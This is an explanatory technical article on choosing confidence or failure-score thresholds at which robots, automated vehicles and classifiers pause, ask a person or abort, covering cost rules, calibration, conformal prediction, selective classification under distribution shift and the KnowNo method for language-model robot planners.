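# Setting confidence thresholds for robots and self-driving vehicles to pause, ask or abort

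## What a stopping threshold decides and what it costs

Many robots and self-driving vehicles compute a failure score while they work, which rises as failure looks more likely. When the score passes a threshold that the designers fixed beforehand, the machine stops, asks a person or gives up the task. Some systems use a confidence score instead and stop when it falls too low. Choosing the threshold is partly statistics and partly a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does, because a low threshold on the failure score interrupts work that would have gone well and a high one lets failures through.

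Suppose a robot arm is carrying a tray of full glasses from a kitchen counter to a table, and halfway across its failure score rises, perhaps because a glass has slid or a reflection has upset the camera. The arm can pause, which delays the delivery by a second or two while it holds the tray still and takes new images. If the score falls, it continues by itself. It can ask, which means holding still and sending a picture to a person who confirms that the tray is level. This takes some of that person's attention, and the arm has to wait for the answer. Or it can abort the delivery and bring the tray to rest somewhere, and then someone usually has to come and deal with what is left.

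European law separates pausing from aborting for cars that park themselves. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that only appears to have left its permitted area, because its position estimate was briefly wrong, may continue as soon as the estimate recovers. If the system recognises damage or misuse, the car must go directly to a final stop.

### An abort is also an action

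A robot that abandons a delivery still has to put the tray down. The arm needs a clear surface, and the robot may have to find one with the same camera that has just become unreliable. Stopping in mid-air leaves the glasses over whoever is sitting below, and cutting the motors may drop them.

When a vehicle aborts a trip, it aims to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that defines driving automation terms, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its current lane or make a longer manoeuvre off the road or back to a depot. The right choice depends on the fault and the place. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with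 a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might stop where it is. *J3016* also treats driving and falling back to a safe stop as separate functions, and warns that a system able to do one may be unable to do the other.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a "minimal risk condition" is only the least risky state available in the situation, which may still be dangerous. They list nearly 30 reasons a vehicle might begin such a stop, from flash ice to a lost radio link, and find that regulations barely cover what should happen afterwards. Somebody has to judge whether the stranded car is safer staying where it is, rejoining traffic, or driving slowly to another spot. European rules let a fully automated vehicle leave the condition only after its own checks or a human operator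 confirm that the cause has gone, and an ISO standard they cite always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. Aborting on the road therefore tends to require a human decision as well.

Stopped vehicles can also harm people outside them. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the roadway near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it out of the way. During severe weather in the same city in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

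Robot arms have the same gap between detecting a problem and responding sensibly to it. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a monitor that raises alarms while a robot performs surgical tasks such as picking up a needle. They state that it does not address recovery, although what the instrument does in the second after an alarm matters a good deal in an operating room.

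### The cost rule

Suppose the score is a probability, p, that the delivery fails if the arm carries on. Let c be the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss that a stop averts in a run that would otherwise have failed. Stopping costs c. Carrying on exposes the arm to an average avoidable loss of p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

With a cost of 1 for interrupting a good delivery and a loss of 50 for a tray of broken glass, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. At a failure probability of 1%, the arm should carry on because the expected loss is only 0.5. At 3%, the expected loss is 1.5, so the arm should stop. This calculation counts the cost of stopping in every run that the arm interrupts. If a designer counts it only in runs that would have gone well, the threshold is c / (c + L), where c is the cost and L is the loss. That gives 1/51, or 1.96%.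 The difference hardly matters when the loss is so much larger than the cost.

The rule comes from pattern recognition and is named after Chow, who published it in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) restate it in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, setting the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of declining to c. The classifier should then decline when the probability of its best answer is at most 1 − c. Dividing the tray's costs by 50 gives the same formula, with c equal to 0.02.

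A 2% threshold seems surprisingly low to anyone who takes an alarm to mean that something is wrong. Just above that threshold, about 49 of every 50 stops are unnecessary. The rule still recommends stopping because the one necessary stop prevents a loss 50 times as large as the loss from a single stop.

All of this depends on p being accurate. Suppose the arm reports a 2% risk in situations where deliveries actually fail 6% of the time. The expected loss from continuing is then 3, three times the loss from stopping, yet the arm continues whenever the reported risk is just under 2%. If the system understates every risk by the same factor of three, the correct threshold on its own scale is about 0.67%. With the threshold left at 2%, the arm continues when the true risk is between 2% and 6%, although it should stop.

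Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated arm gives a 2% probability of failure on many occasions, it fails on about 2 in 100 of them. (Engineers also use the word to mean setting a threshold on held-out data, which is data not used in training.) The rule needs this agreement only near the threshold. A system that reports 40% when the truth is 60% makes the same decision either way. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe in general terms, once the probability is known to be on one side of the threshold, its exact value doesn't affect the decision. Unfortunately, failures are rare near a 2% threshold, so checking calibration there is slow. If the true failure rate is 6%, 50 runs produce one failure or none about 19% of the time, and one failure is what a tester would expect if the true rate were 2%.

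Designers also cannot assume that a neural network's output is a usable probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that such estimates can be unreliable when the model has the wrong form or is very flexible, and they propose a method that learns when to decline without estimating probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates contained significant errors. Fumera and colleagues instead used several thresholds, related to the classes in the data.

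Designers also easily get the other input, L, wrong. L is the loss that stopping averts, which may be much less than the loss from a failure. If half the glasses break even when the arm stops in time, stopping averts 25 and the threshold doubles to 4%. An arm that keeps the old setting stops at a risk of 3%, which costs 1 and saves an expected 0.75. Late alarms and clumsy aborts also reduce L. If one abort in a hundred drops the tray, each abort carries an extra expected cost of 0.5, which raises a 2% threshold to 3% even if stopping otherwise averts the full loss.

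The threshold on the reported score should be lower if the score understates the risk and higher if stopping is ineffective. A team that finds its robot arm stopping too rarely cannot tell from that alone whether to correct the risk score or the estimate of how well stopping works.

Pausing, asking and aborting have different costs and effects, so one score can have several thresholds. The arm should move from a milder response to a stronger one when the risk p exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra loss averted. Suppose a pause costs 0.1 and averts 10 of the 50 units of loss, while a question costs 1 and averts 45. Pausing is then better than continuing above a risk of 0.1/10, or 1%, and asking is better than pausing above 0.9/35, or about 2.6%. An abort that costs 4 and averts the whole loss is best only above 60%, because it costs 3 more than a question and averts only 5 more. The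 order can change with other numbers. If nobody is available to answer, asking averts nothing and should be left out of the comparison.

### False alarms when failures are rare

A false alarm is a pause, question or abort in a run that would have gone well. A missed failure is a run that fails without the score crossing the threshold in time. For a given score, lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed failures. It also reduces coverage, the share of cases in which the machine acts without stopping or asking. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better score.

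The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the robot fails. Suppose 1% of deliveries fail, and the monitor catches 90% of those failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of successful deliveries. Out of 10,000 deliveries, 100 fail, and 90 of those trigger an alarm. Of the 9,900 that succeed, 495 also trigger an alarm. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real, so the person answering them sees between five and six false alarms for each real one.

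Laboratory tests hide this effect because researchers need many failures to count how many a monitor catches. Huang and colleagues evaluated their surgical monitor on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successes, so more than 99% of the alarms were real. If only 1% of runs had failed and both rates had stayed the same, about 28% of the alarms would have been real.

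A threshold can be right even when only a small share of its alarms are real. In the tray example, the 585 stops cost 585 and the 90 real ones avert a loss of 4,500. This holds only if the person treats the last alarm of the shift as carefully as the first. People who receive many alarms that need no action respond more slowly, less often or less carefully, which is known as alarm fatigue. In the cost rule, their inattention lowers L. The stops in this example cost more than they avert once each real alarm averts less than 6.5 on average, about an eighth of the loss at stake.

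### Thresholds from successful runs alone

Many robot monitors produce a score that is not a probability. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) work with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They make four slightly altered copies of the network and measure how far the movements proposed by the copies and the original disagree. A disagreement of 0.03 does not obviously correspond to any particular chance of breaking a glass. Converting it into a failure probability would take many failed runs, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce.

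Conformal prediction avoids that requirement. It sets a threshold from ranked calibration scores so that an error rate stays below a chosen limit, provided new cases resemble the calibration cases. In the split version, designers keep the calibration data apart from the training data. Both Lee and Har and Huang and colleagues apply it to rollouts, complete attempts by a robot at a task, in the following way:

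1. Collect N successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest failure score that each one reached. The peak is the right number to keep because a single crossing, at any moment, raises the alarm.
3. Sort the N peaks from smallest to largest.
4. Choose α, the tolerated probability of a false alarm in a successful rollout, and compute k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
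5. Use the k-th smallest peak as the threshold, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds it.

With α at 0.05, the arithmetic for three sizes of calibration set runs as follows.

| Successful rollouts, N | (N + 1) × 0.95 | k | Threshold | Chance of a false alarm in a new successful rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.45 | 11 | None: there is no 11th score | No finite threshold meets the limit |
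| 19 | 19 | 19 | The largest score | 1 in 20, or 5% |
| 50 | 48.45 | 49 | The second-largest score | 2 in 51, or 3.9% |

The last column assumes no ties. The formula works because, if nothing distinguishes a new successful rollout from the 50 old ones, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 49th calibration score only if it lands in one of the top two places. The "+1" in the formula counts the new rollout. The smallest calibration set that supports a 5% limit has 19 rollouts. Lee and Har used 50 for each group of tasks in their simulated tests. Huang and colleagues used 19 for each task in the surgical study, so a single jerky success could set the threshold.

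The condition that nothing distinguishes the new rollout is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the order of the rollouts, old and new, leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain that this is weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. For the tray, exchangeability fails if the team calibrates with half-empty glasses and then serves full ones, or if it discards awkward-looking successes before computing the threshold.

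Even when the condition holds, the guarantee only limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs, which is narrower than "95% reliable" suggests. It doesn't limit missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy the bound and catch only about one failure in twenty. The guarantee also doesn't determine what share of alarms will be false, which still depends on how often the robot fails. The formula omits the costs c and L, so a designer has to account for them when choosing α. That requires some knowledge of how many failures the monitor catches at each setting.

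The bound is also an average over calibration sets. A team that happens to record 19 unusually smooth runs gets a threshold that is too low, and continues to use it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 19 peaks fall in the lower 90% of the distribution is 0.9 to the power 19, or 13.5%. The monitor's real false-alarm rate is then above 10%, twice the nominal limit. With 50 runs, the chance of a rate that high is about 3.4%. Using several monitors loosens the limit further. Huang and colleagues calibrate the wrist camera and a fixed camera separately, each at 5%, so if the robot stops when either one raises an alarm, the theory alone allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

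Averages over situations can be just as misleading. If one delivery in ten involves a full tray, a monitor can meet a 5% limit on false alarms while raising them on half of the full trays and none of the others. *Robust Validation* (2020) notes that the standard method gives no guarantee for a particular input, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can give one without assumptions about the data. Classifiers that sometimes decline to answer can have a guarantee on the error rate among the answers they give, but that is also an average over cases.

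A robot in use seldom stays in the conditions it was calibrated in. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations used for calibration and those the robot meets in use, such as a new kitchen, a darker room or a different set of glasses. Calibration drift is the gradual loss of calibration as sensors, hardware, software or surroundings change, for example when the lens hazes over, the gripper wears or an update alters the scores. *Robust Validation* stresses that the conformal bound can fail when only the mix of inputs changes, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Lee and Har therefore limit their guarantee to successful runs under the original conditions and test the threshold by experiment in all other cases.

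Upward drift in the scores is a nuisance, but people notice it because the arm keeps stopping for no reason. Downward drift is harder to notice because the arm stops less often, which looks like an improvement until a tray falls.

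## An image classifier that declines to answer

Selective prediction means letting a model decline some cases. C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of guessing, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave the subject a general theory in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They had driving in mind and described a network that could alert the human driver before it reached a situation it couldn't handle. Their experiments used photographs, which are a much easier case because a photograph doesn't change while a person reviews it.

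### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier has two parts: an ordinary classifier that gives every image x a label, and a selection function g that determines whether the system answers with that label. The system answers if g(x) is 1 and declines if g(x) is 0. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's version, g(x) is 1 whenever a confidence score reaches a threshold. For this score they mostly used the largest output of the network's softmax layer, the final step that turns raw outputs into positive numbers adding up to 1. They also tried running the network many times with random units switched off and measuring how much the output varied. This took more computing and did worse on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the system answered 60% of the images, more than 20% of its answers were wrong using the repeated runs, compared with 10% using the softmax score.

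Coverage is then the average of g. Selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given, so declined images aren't counted.

Suppose a classifier labels ten images with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.65, 0.52 and 0.41, and gets the ones at 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41 wrong. Five of the possible thresholds give these results:

| Lowest confidence answered | Answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
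|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.77 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.65 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.41 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a good score, the curve stays near zero on the left and climbs only as the system starts to answer doubtful images. A score unrelated to correctness gives a roughly flat line, here at 30%, because declining then removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. The jump to 25% at 40% coverage comes from one confident mistake. In a sample of thousands, one mistake would hardly show, but a network that was often wrong at high confidence would still produce a hump on the left of the curve.

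A designer who wanted at most 15% of answers to be wrong would be rash to pick 0.77 from this table. At that threshold the classifier gave seven answers and got one wrong, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 52%.

### Certifying the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, searches for a threshold and computes how bad the true error rate could be. It works as follows:

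1. The designer names a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail, and supplies m labelled images that played no part in training the network.
2. The procedure sorts these images by confidence and takes the score of the middle one as a trial threshold.
3. It counts the n images that reach the threshold and the e wrong answers among them.
4. It finds the error rate b at which a classifier would make e or fewer mistakes in n answers with a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of trials in the whole search. In symbols, b solves Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, with j running from 0 to e.
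5. If b is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold so that the system answers more images. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each trial halves the range that remains, so k is log₂ m, rounded up.
6. It returns the last threshold together with its bound b.

Step 4 is the binomial tail bound. If the true error rate were higher than b, so few mistakes would be very unlikely. Dividing δ by k corrects for trying several thresholds, any of which might have looked good by luck. With 25,000 labelled images, the search takes 15 trials. At δ = 0.001, certifying a 2% error rate then takes at least 476 answers with no mistakes, or more if there are any.

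The confidence score doesn't have to be a probability, because the procedure uses it only to rank the images and gets the error rates from the labelled data. A score that ranks the images badly reduces coverage. In severe cases the search can end with a bound far from the target, so the procedure returns the bound along with the threshold.

For the main experiment, Geifman and El-Yaniv used an existing image network, ResNet-50. They set the threshold on half of about 50,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on the other half. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. With a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.001, the system answered 59.35% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong. An older network, VGG-16, answered 53.5% under the same target. When only the best guess counted, ResNet-50 could answer at most about 26% of the images with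 a 2% target.

The 99.9% confidence applies to the draw of labelled images. At most one draw in a thousand would lead the procedure to return a threshold whose true error rate exceeded its bound.

Few designers have 25,000 labelled cases. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a similar bound with much smaller sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% error target, a threshold on entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its output over the classes, let the system answer 84.82% of the test images with 2.05% wrong. The observed error was less than half the target because the bound had to allow for chance variation in the sample and for the 315 candidate rules Gogulapati compared. With 250 labelled images, the bound could not certify the 5% target for a score based on the distance between an image's internal features and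 the average for its class. At Gogulapati's level of strictness, a rule needs at least 171 answers without a mistake, so with only 250 images, one wrong answer given high confidence can be enough to prevent certification.

### A price or a limit

Under Chow's cost rule, a classifier declines whenever the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of declining. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead followed El-Yaniv and Wiener in fixing the error rate. They argued that meaningful costs are often hard to work out, and gave the cost of disengaging an autopilot as an example. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the same alternative as maximising coverage while keeping the selective risk under a limit.

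The two approaches can give quite different thresholds because one applies a penalty to each image and the other limits the average. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ResNet-50 figures show this. The last column below follows from their coverage and error figures.

| Target error | Coverage | Error among all answers | Error among the answers added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59.35% | 1.89% | |
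| 5% | 88.46% | 4.64% | about 10% |
| 7% | 94.84% | 6.29% | about 30% |

When the error limit rises from 5% to 7%, the classifier answers more images but gets nearly a third of the extra ones wrong. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining. The cost rule would then decline any image with more than a 10% chance of error, including most of those extra images. The 7% limit lets the classifier answer them because its many easy images keep the average error down. An error limit also treats every mistake equally, whether the classifier confuses two breeds of dog or misses a pedestrian.

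A penalty for each refusal is therefore the better choice when the designer can express errors and refusals in the same unit and trusts the probabilities near the threshold. A limit on the error rate suits a designer who has promised a customer or regulator a certain rate and has enough labelled data to certify it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers systems limited by how fast someone can process the declined cases. If reviewers can handle 200 images a day out of 10,000, the designer can decline the 2% with the lowest confidence and accept whatever error rate remains.

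### When the pictures change

The guarantee assumes that the labelled images and the new ones are independent draws from the same population. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports how a conformal threshold set on clean ImageNet photographs performs on artificially damaged ones. The system gives each image a list of plausible labels, and an empty list counts as declining. It declined 6.3% of images after a moderate change in brightness and 75.7% after a severe loss of contrast. After the loss of contrast, the true label appeared on the list for only 5.3% of all these images, so even among those that received any labels, at most 22% received the right one. Severe warping was worse in practice, because the system declined only 16.4% of the images even though fewer than a third of the remaining lists contained the true label. Someone monitoring only how often the system declined would have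 noticed the loss of contrast but could easily have missed the warping.

Moving the threshold can fix some of this, as long as the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that this ranking can disappear too. In tests on Earth-observation images, declining the least confident 10% improved accuracy on clean data. As the researchers damaged the images more severely, the improvement shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models, declining lowered accuracy. Those models would have been right more often on the images they declined than on the ones they answered, and no threshold on such a score helps.

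In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news item. They certified thresholds to keep the error rate at or below 10% with 90% confidence, then tested them in nine changed settings with three training runs each. When the score was the largest output probability, the smaller of their two main models exceeded 10% error in 15 of the 27 tests and the larger one in 5. A learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two reduced these counts to 5 and 3. A 90% guarantee would allow two or three failures in 27 tests even if nothing had changed, so the learned score did fairly well, although the tests share items and are not independent.

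The system did much worse when the team removed the correct option from the list. It should have declined every item, since every possible answer was wrong, but it still answered about 64% of them with the smaller model and 83% with the larger. A score that compares the options with one another is little help in detecting that all of them are wrong.

The same team found that when they tightened the error target to 5%, the original tasks alone were mostly not enough to certify a threshold. The systems answered between 0% and 1.4% of the changed cases, so they hardly ever exceeded the error limit.

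### A certificate that may refuse

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, rule out that kind of success by requiring a minimum coverage. The operator promises to answer at least a given share of questions in the new setting and to get at most a given share of those answers wrong. The procedure either returns a threshold that meets both promises with a stated confidence or certifies none.

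The method handles covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and correct answers unchanged. It starts from a list of thresholds fixed in advance. To bound the error rate, it weights each labelled example from the old setting according to how much more common such inputs are in the new one. To bound coverage, it counts how often the system would answer unlabelled inputs from the new setting. A threshold has to pass both tests, with a margin for mistakes in the weights.

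Liu and colleagues tried this on question answering, using the SQuAD collection as the old setting and NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles, as the new one. They required at least 60% coverage and at most 10% error. They ran the procedure 1,000 times on resampled data with each of two language models, and it never certified a threshold. From 4,212 labelled NewsQA questions, they later estimated that at 10% error the weaker model, Llama-3-8B, could answer only about 5% of the questions, and the stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about 21%. These estimates suggest that the procedure was right to certify nothing, because no threshold could have met both requirements. A simpler method, which chose a threshold from estimated error rates without any safety margin, accepted one for Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of the repetitions, and 27.8% of the answers it let through were wrong.

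This caution greatly reduces how many problems the procedure can certify. In a separate audit on 1,024 artificial problems, it certified 583 when the researchers gave it the exact weights but only 8 when it had to estimate them. It certified nothing false in either case. In one example, estimating the weights raised the amount of data needed for reliable certification from about 16,000 cases to about a million. A refusal may therefore mean that the designer's target can't be met or that there is too little data. The procedure reports which test failed, but the researchers needed the extra labelled questions to tell these explanations apart.

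Reweighting also can't help when the relation between inputs and answers changes. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 ways of putting a 95% interval around a predicted measurement, such as the strength of concrete. In conditions far from the training data, the intervals of the 11 methods that always answered contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. The other method reweighted its calibration data and could decline to answer, and it declined in 85% of these cases. It declined nearly everything when the inputs lay outside the training range. But when a jet engine developed a new kind of fault, or an air-quality sensor entered its first winter, the readings mostly stayed within familiar ranges. Weighting by how unusual the inputs look gives no warning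 in such cases, and Lawal and colleagues note that the method tends to answer even though its guarantee no longer holds.

### Video with most of the frames missing

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested a model with less evidence by showing it fewer video frames. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames per video and then with only 6, and reported a confidence with each answer. With 15 to 18 frames, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 cut the error rate among answered questions from 23.6% to 9.4%, while coverage fell from 98.7% to 63.7%. With six frames, median confidence stayed at 0.9, but coverage at the same threshold fell to 53.7%, with an error rate of 9.3%.

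The results are less alarming than Ortiz's conclusion that the model's confidence fails to track how much evidence it has, and that a threshold on it is unsafe when the video degrades. The threshold kept the error steady, as a designer would want. Without a threshold, losing two-thirds of the frames raised the error only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so it removed less than two-thirds of the useful information. Average reported confidence fell by 2.8 percentage points, close to the 3.8-point fall in accuracy. In Ortiz's own example of overconfidence, the model was given six frames and wrongly answered a question about two dogs with a reported confidence of 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have caught the error.

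The breakdown by type of question better supports Ortiz's worry. For questions about how or why something happened and about the order of events, the system answered less often and was right more often when it did. For descriptive questions, such as where a scene takes place, it still answered 81 out of 100, but its mistakes among those answers rose from 6 (7.4%) to 11 (13.6%). These numbers are too small to settle much, but the steady overall error rate of about 9% concealed the rise. Ortiz recommends monitoring the number of frames directly, which is sensible whatever one makes of the confidence scores, because a missing camera feed is much easier to detect than a slight fall in average confidence.

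### The same rule on a robot arm

A robot makes decisions in sequence, so a small chance of stopping at each step adds up. If an arm checks its confidence 300 times during a task and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 95% of good runs will contain at least one false alarm. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study this problem in *Learning When to Stop* for robots and other systems that learn by imitating an expert. They show that applying a selective classifier separately at each step requires an allowance for error at every step, and in their analysis the amount of data needed then grows with the square of the number of steps.

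Their alternative evaluates the run as a whole. It keeps a small set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that all agree with the expert's demonstrations. One policy controls the robot, which stops at the first step where any of the others would act differently. Choosing the set requires recordings of the expert in the new surroundings, but these need not include the expert's actions. The work is theoretical, and a team moving a robot arm to a new kitchen might have no such recordings.

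Labelled data are also harder to get for a robot arm than for an image classifier. Even for one threshold fixed in advance, certifying a failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence takes 149 completed runs without a failure. A classifier can process 149 photographs in seconds, but the arm has to carry 149 trays. The arm's earlier movements also affect what the camera sees later, so recordings made under one threshold may not represent what happens under another.

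Declining also takes time. A reviewer can label a rejected photograph just as well the next morning, but by the time a person looks at a picture from a robot arm, the scene may have changed, particularly if the object is slipping.

Goel and colleagues count losses only up to the moment of stopping, so their model assigns no loss to the stop itself. This is nearly true for an image classifier, because stopping doesn't change the photograph. But a robot arm may be holding a full glass over the edge of a table when it stops, and the calculation leaves out whatever happens to the glass next.

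## A kitchen robot that asks which bowl is meant

A robot that asks before it picks anything up avoids most of the trouble of stopping halfway, because its gripper is empty and the counter will probably look the same when the answer arrives. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first well-known confirmation threshold for robots of this kind. Its method, KnowNo, is for robots that use a large language model to turn an instruction into a next step, such as putting a particular bowl in the microwave. These models can be very confident about a wrong step, and people often give instructions that fit several steps equally well.

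### From a list of options to a question

KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the objects in view and the instruction, and proposes four different next steps.
2. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
3. It asks the model for the letter of the correct option and records the probability the model gives to each letter. These probabilities are the scores.
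4. It keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. Statisticians call the options that remain a prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person halts the robot if the right option is missing.

The robot scores letters rather than whole sentences because a language model tends to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, regardless of meaning. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, the robot asked about every instruction that was vague about a number, compared with 79% when it used letters.

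The threshold comes from applying the conformal ranking rule, described earlier for the tray of glasses, to the scores that the model gave the right option in labelled examples. Suppose a team has 19 examples, and the five lowest scores are 0.04, 0.11, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30. To keep the right option on the list at least 75% of the time, the rule selects the fifth-lowest score, 0.30. For 85%, it selects the third-lowest, 0.20.

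Now someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. With invented scores, the two thresholds lead to different behaviour:

| Option | Score | Threshold 0.30 (75% target) | Threshold 0.20 (85% target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.62 | Kept | Kept |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.24 | Dropped | Kept |
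| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.06 | Dropped | Dropped |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | Dropped | Dropped |
| What the robot does | | Heats the plastic bowl | Asks "plastic or metal?" |

A lower threshold usually makes the robot ask more often because it leaves more options on the list, whereas the image classifier declined more often when its threshold was higher. The question seems unnecessary in this example because the model's first choice was the safe one, but if the model had given 0.62 to the metal bowl and 0.24 to the plastic one, the robot with the 0.30 threshold would have put metal in the microwave without asking.

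### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold for each kind of task on 400 labelled scenarios. Labelling took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several. An ordinary conformal threshold meets its target only on average over calibration sets, so the team calibrated for a higher level to make the original target hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn. With 400 scenarios, an 85% target requires calibrating for about 89%.

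A simulated arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table, with 200 trials for each method in each of three settings. KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. Its help rate, the share of cases in which the robot asks, depended heavily on what was unclear in the instructions. The rate was 18% when instructions used odd names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, 69% when they were vague about position ("next to the green bowl") and 79% when they were vague about number ("a few blocks").

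The alternatives each had a drawback. Asking the language model whether it was certain did not let the user set a success rate. Running it 20 times with different example prompts worked well at looser targets, but needed 20 times as much computing, and in some scenarios none of the runs chose the right option. Simple Set, a simpler method, adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a chosen level.

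Two more tests used real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, but the model had been told only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched items, put them in drawers or threw them away. Ren and colleagues first tuned Simple Set in simulation to match KnowNo's planning success, so they could compare which method asked for help less often.

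| Test and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of runs, 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | tuned to match | 76% | 72% | 100% of runs, 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | tuned to match | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

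KnowNo met both planning targets with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still asked in two-thirds of the kitchen tasks and nearly every sorting run. The tests contained many ambiguous instructions by design, so a household robot might ask less often. In the kitchen, the questions raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%. Very roughly, three in eight questions changed the outcome. In the rest, the robot's first choice was already correct or the correct option was missing from the list.

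The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because its movements failed about one time in seven. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of step. It assumes that the robot can carry out that step and that the text given to the language model correctly describes the objects on the counter.

### What the success rate assumes about people

The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly. If that person always picks the right option when it is on the list, the robot chooses wrongly only when the list omits the right option, and the threshold limits how often that happens. Ren and colleagues write this assumption into the algorithm and leave human error for future work.

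Even a small rate of wrong answers matters when the robot asks often. In the kitchen test, if people answered 5% of questions wrongly, the share of correct plans could fall by as much as 3.4 percentage points, from 87% to just under 84%, below the target. With 10% wrong answers, it could fall to about 80%. The assumption that people answer correctly is also harder to defend when many machines ask at once, as Waymo's cars did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

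When several options would do, such as either of two sodas, the list needs to contain only one of them. For tasks with several steps, the proof assumes that the person chooses whichever acceptable option the model scored highest, so the robot presents the options in order of score. The proof doesn't cover a person who chooses the lower-scored soda because they prefer it.

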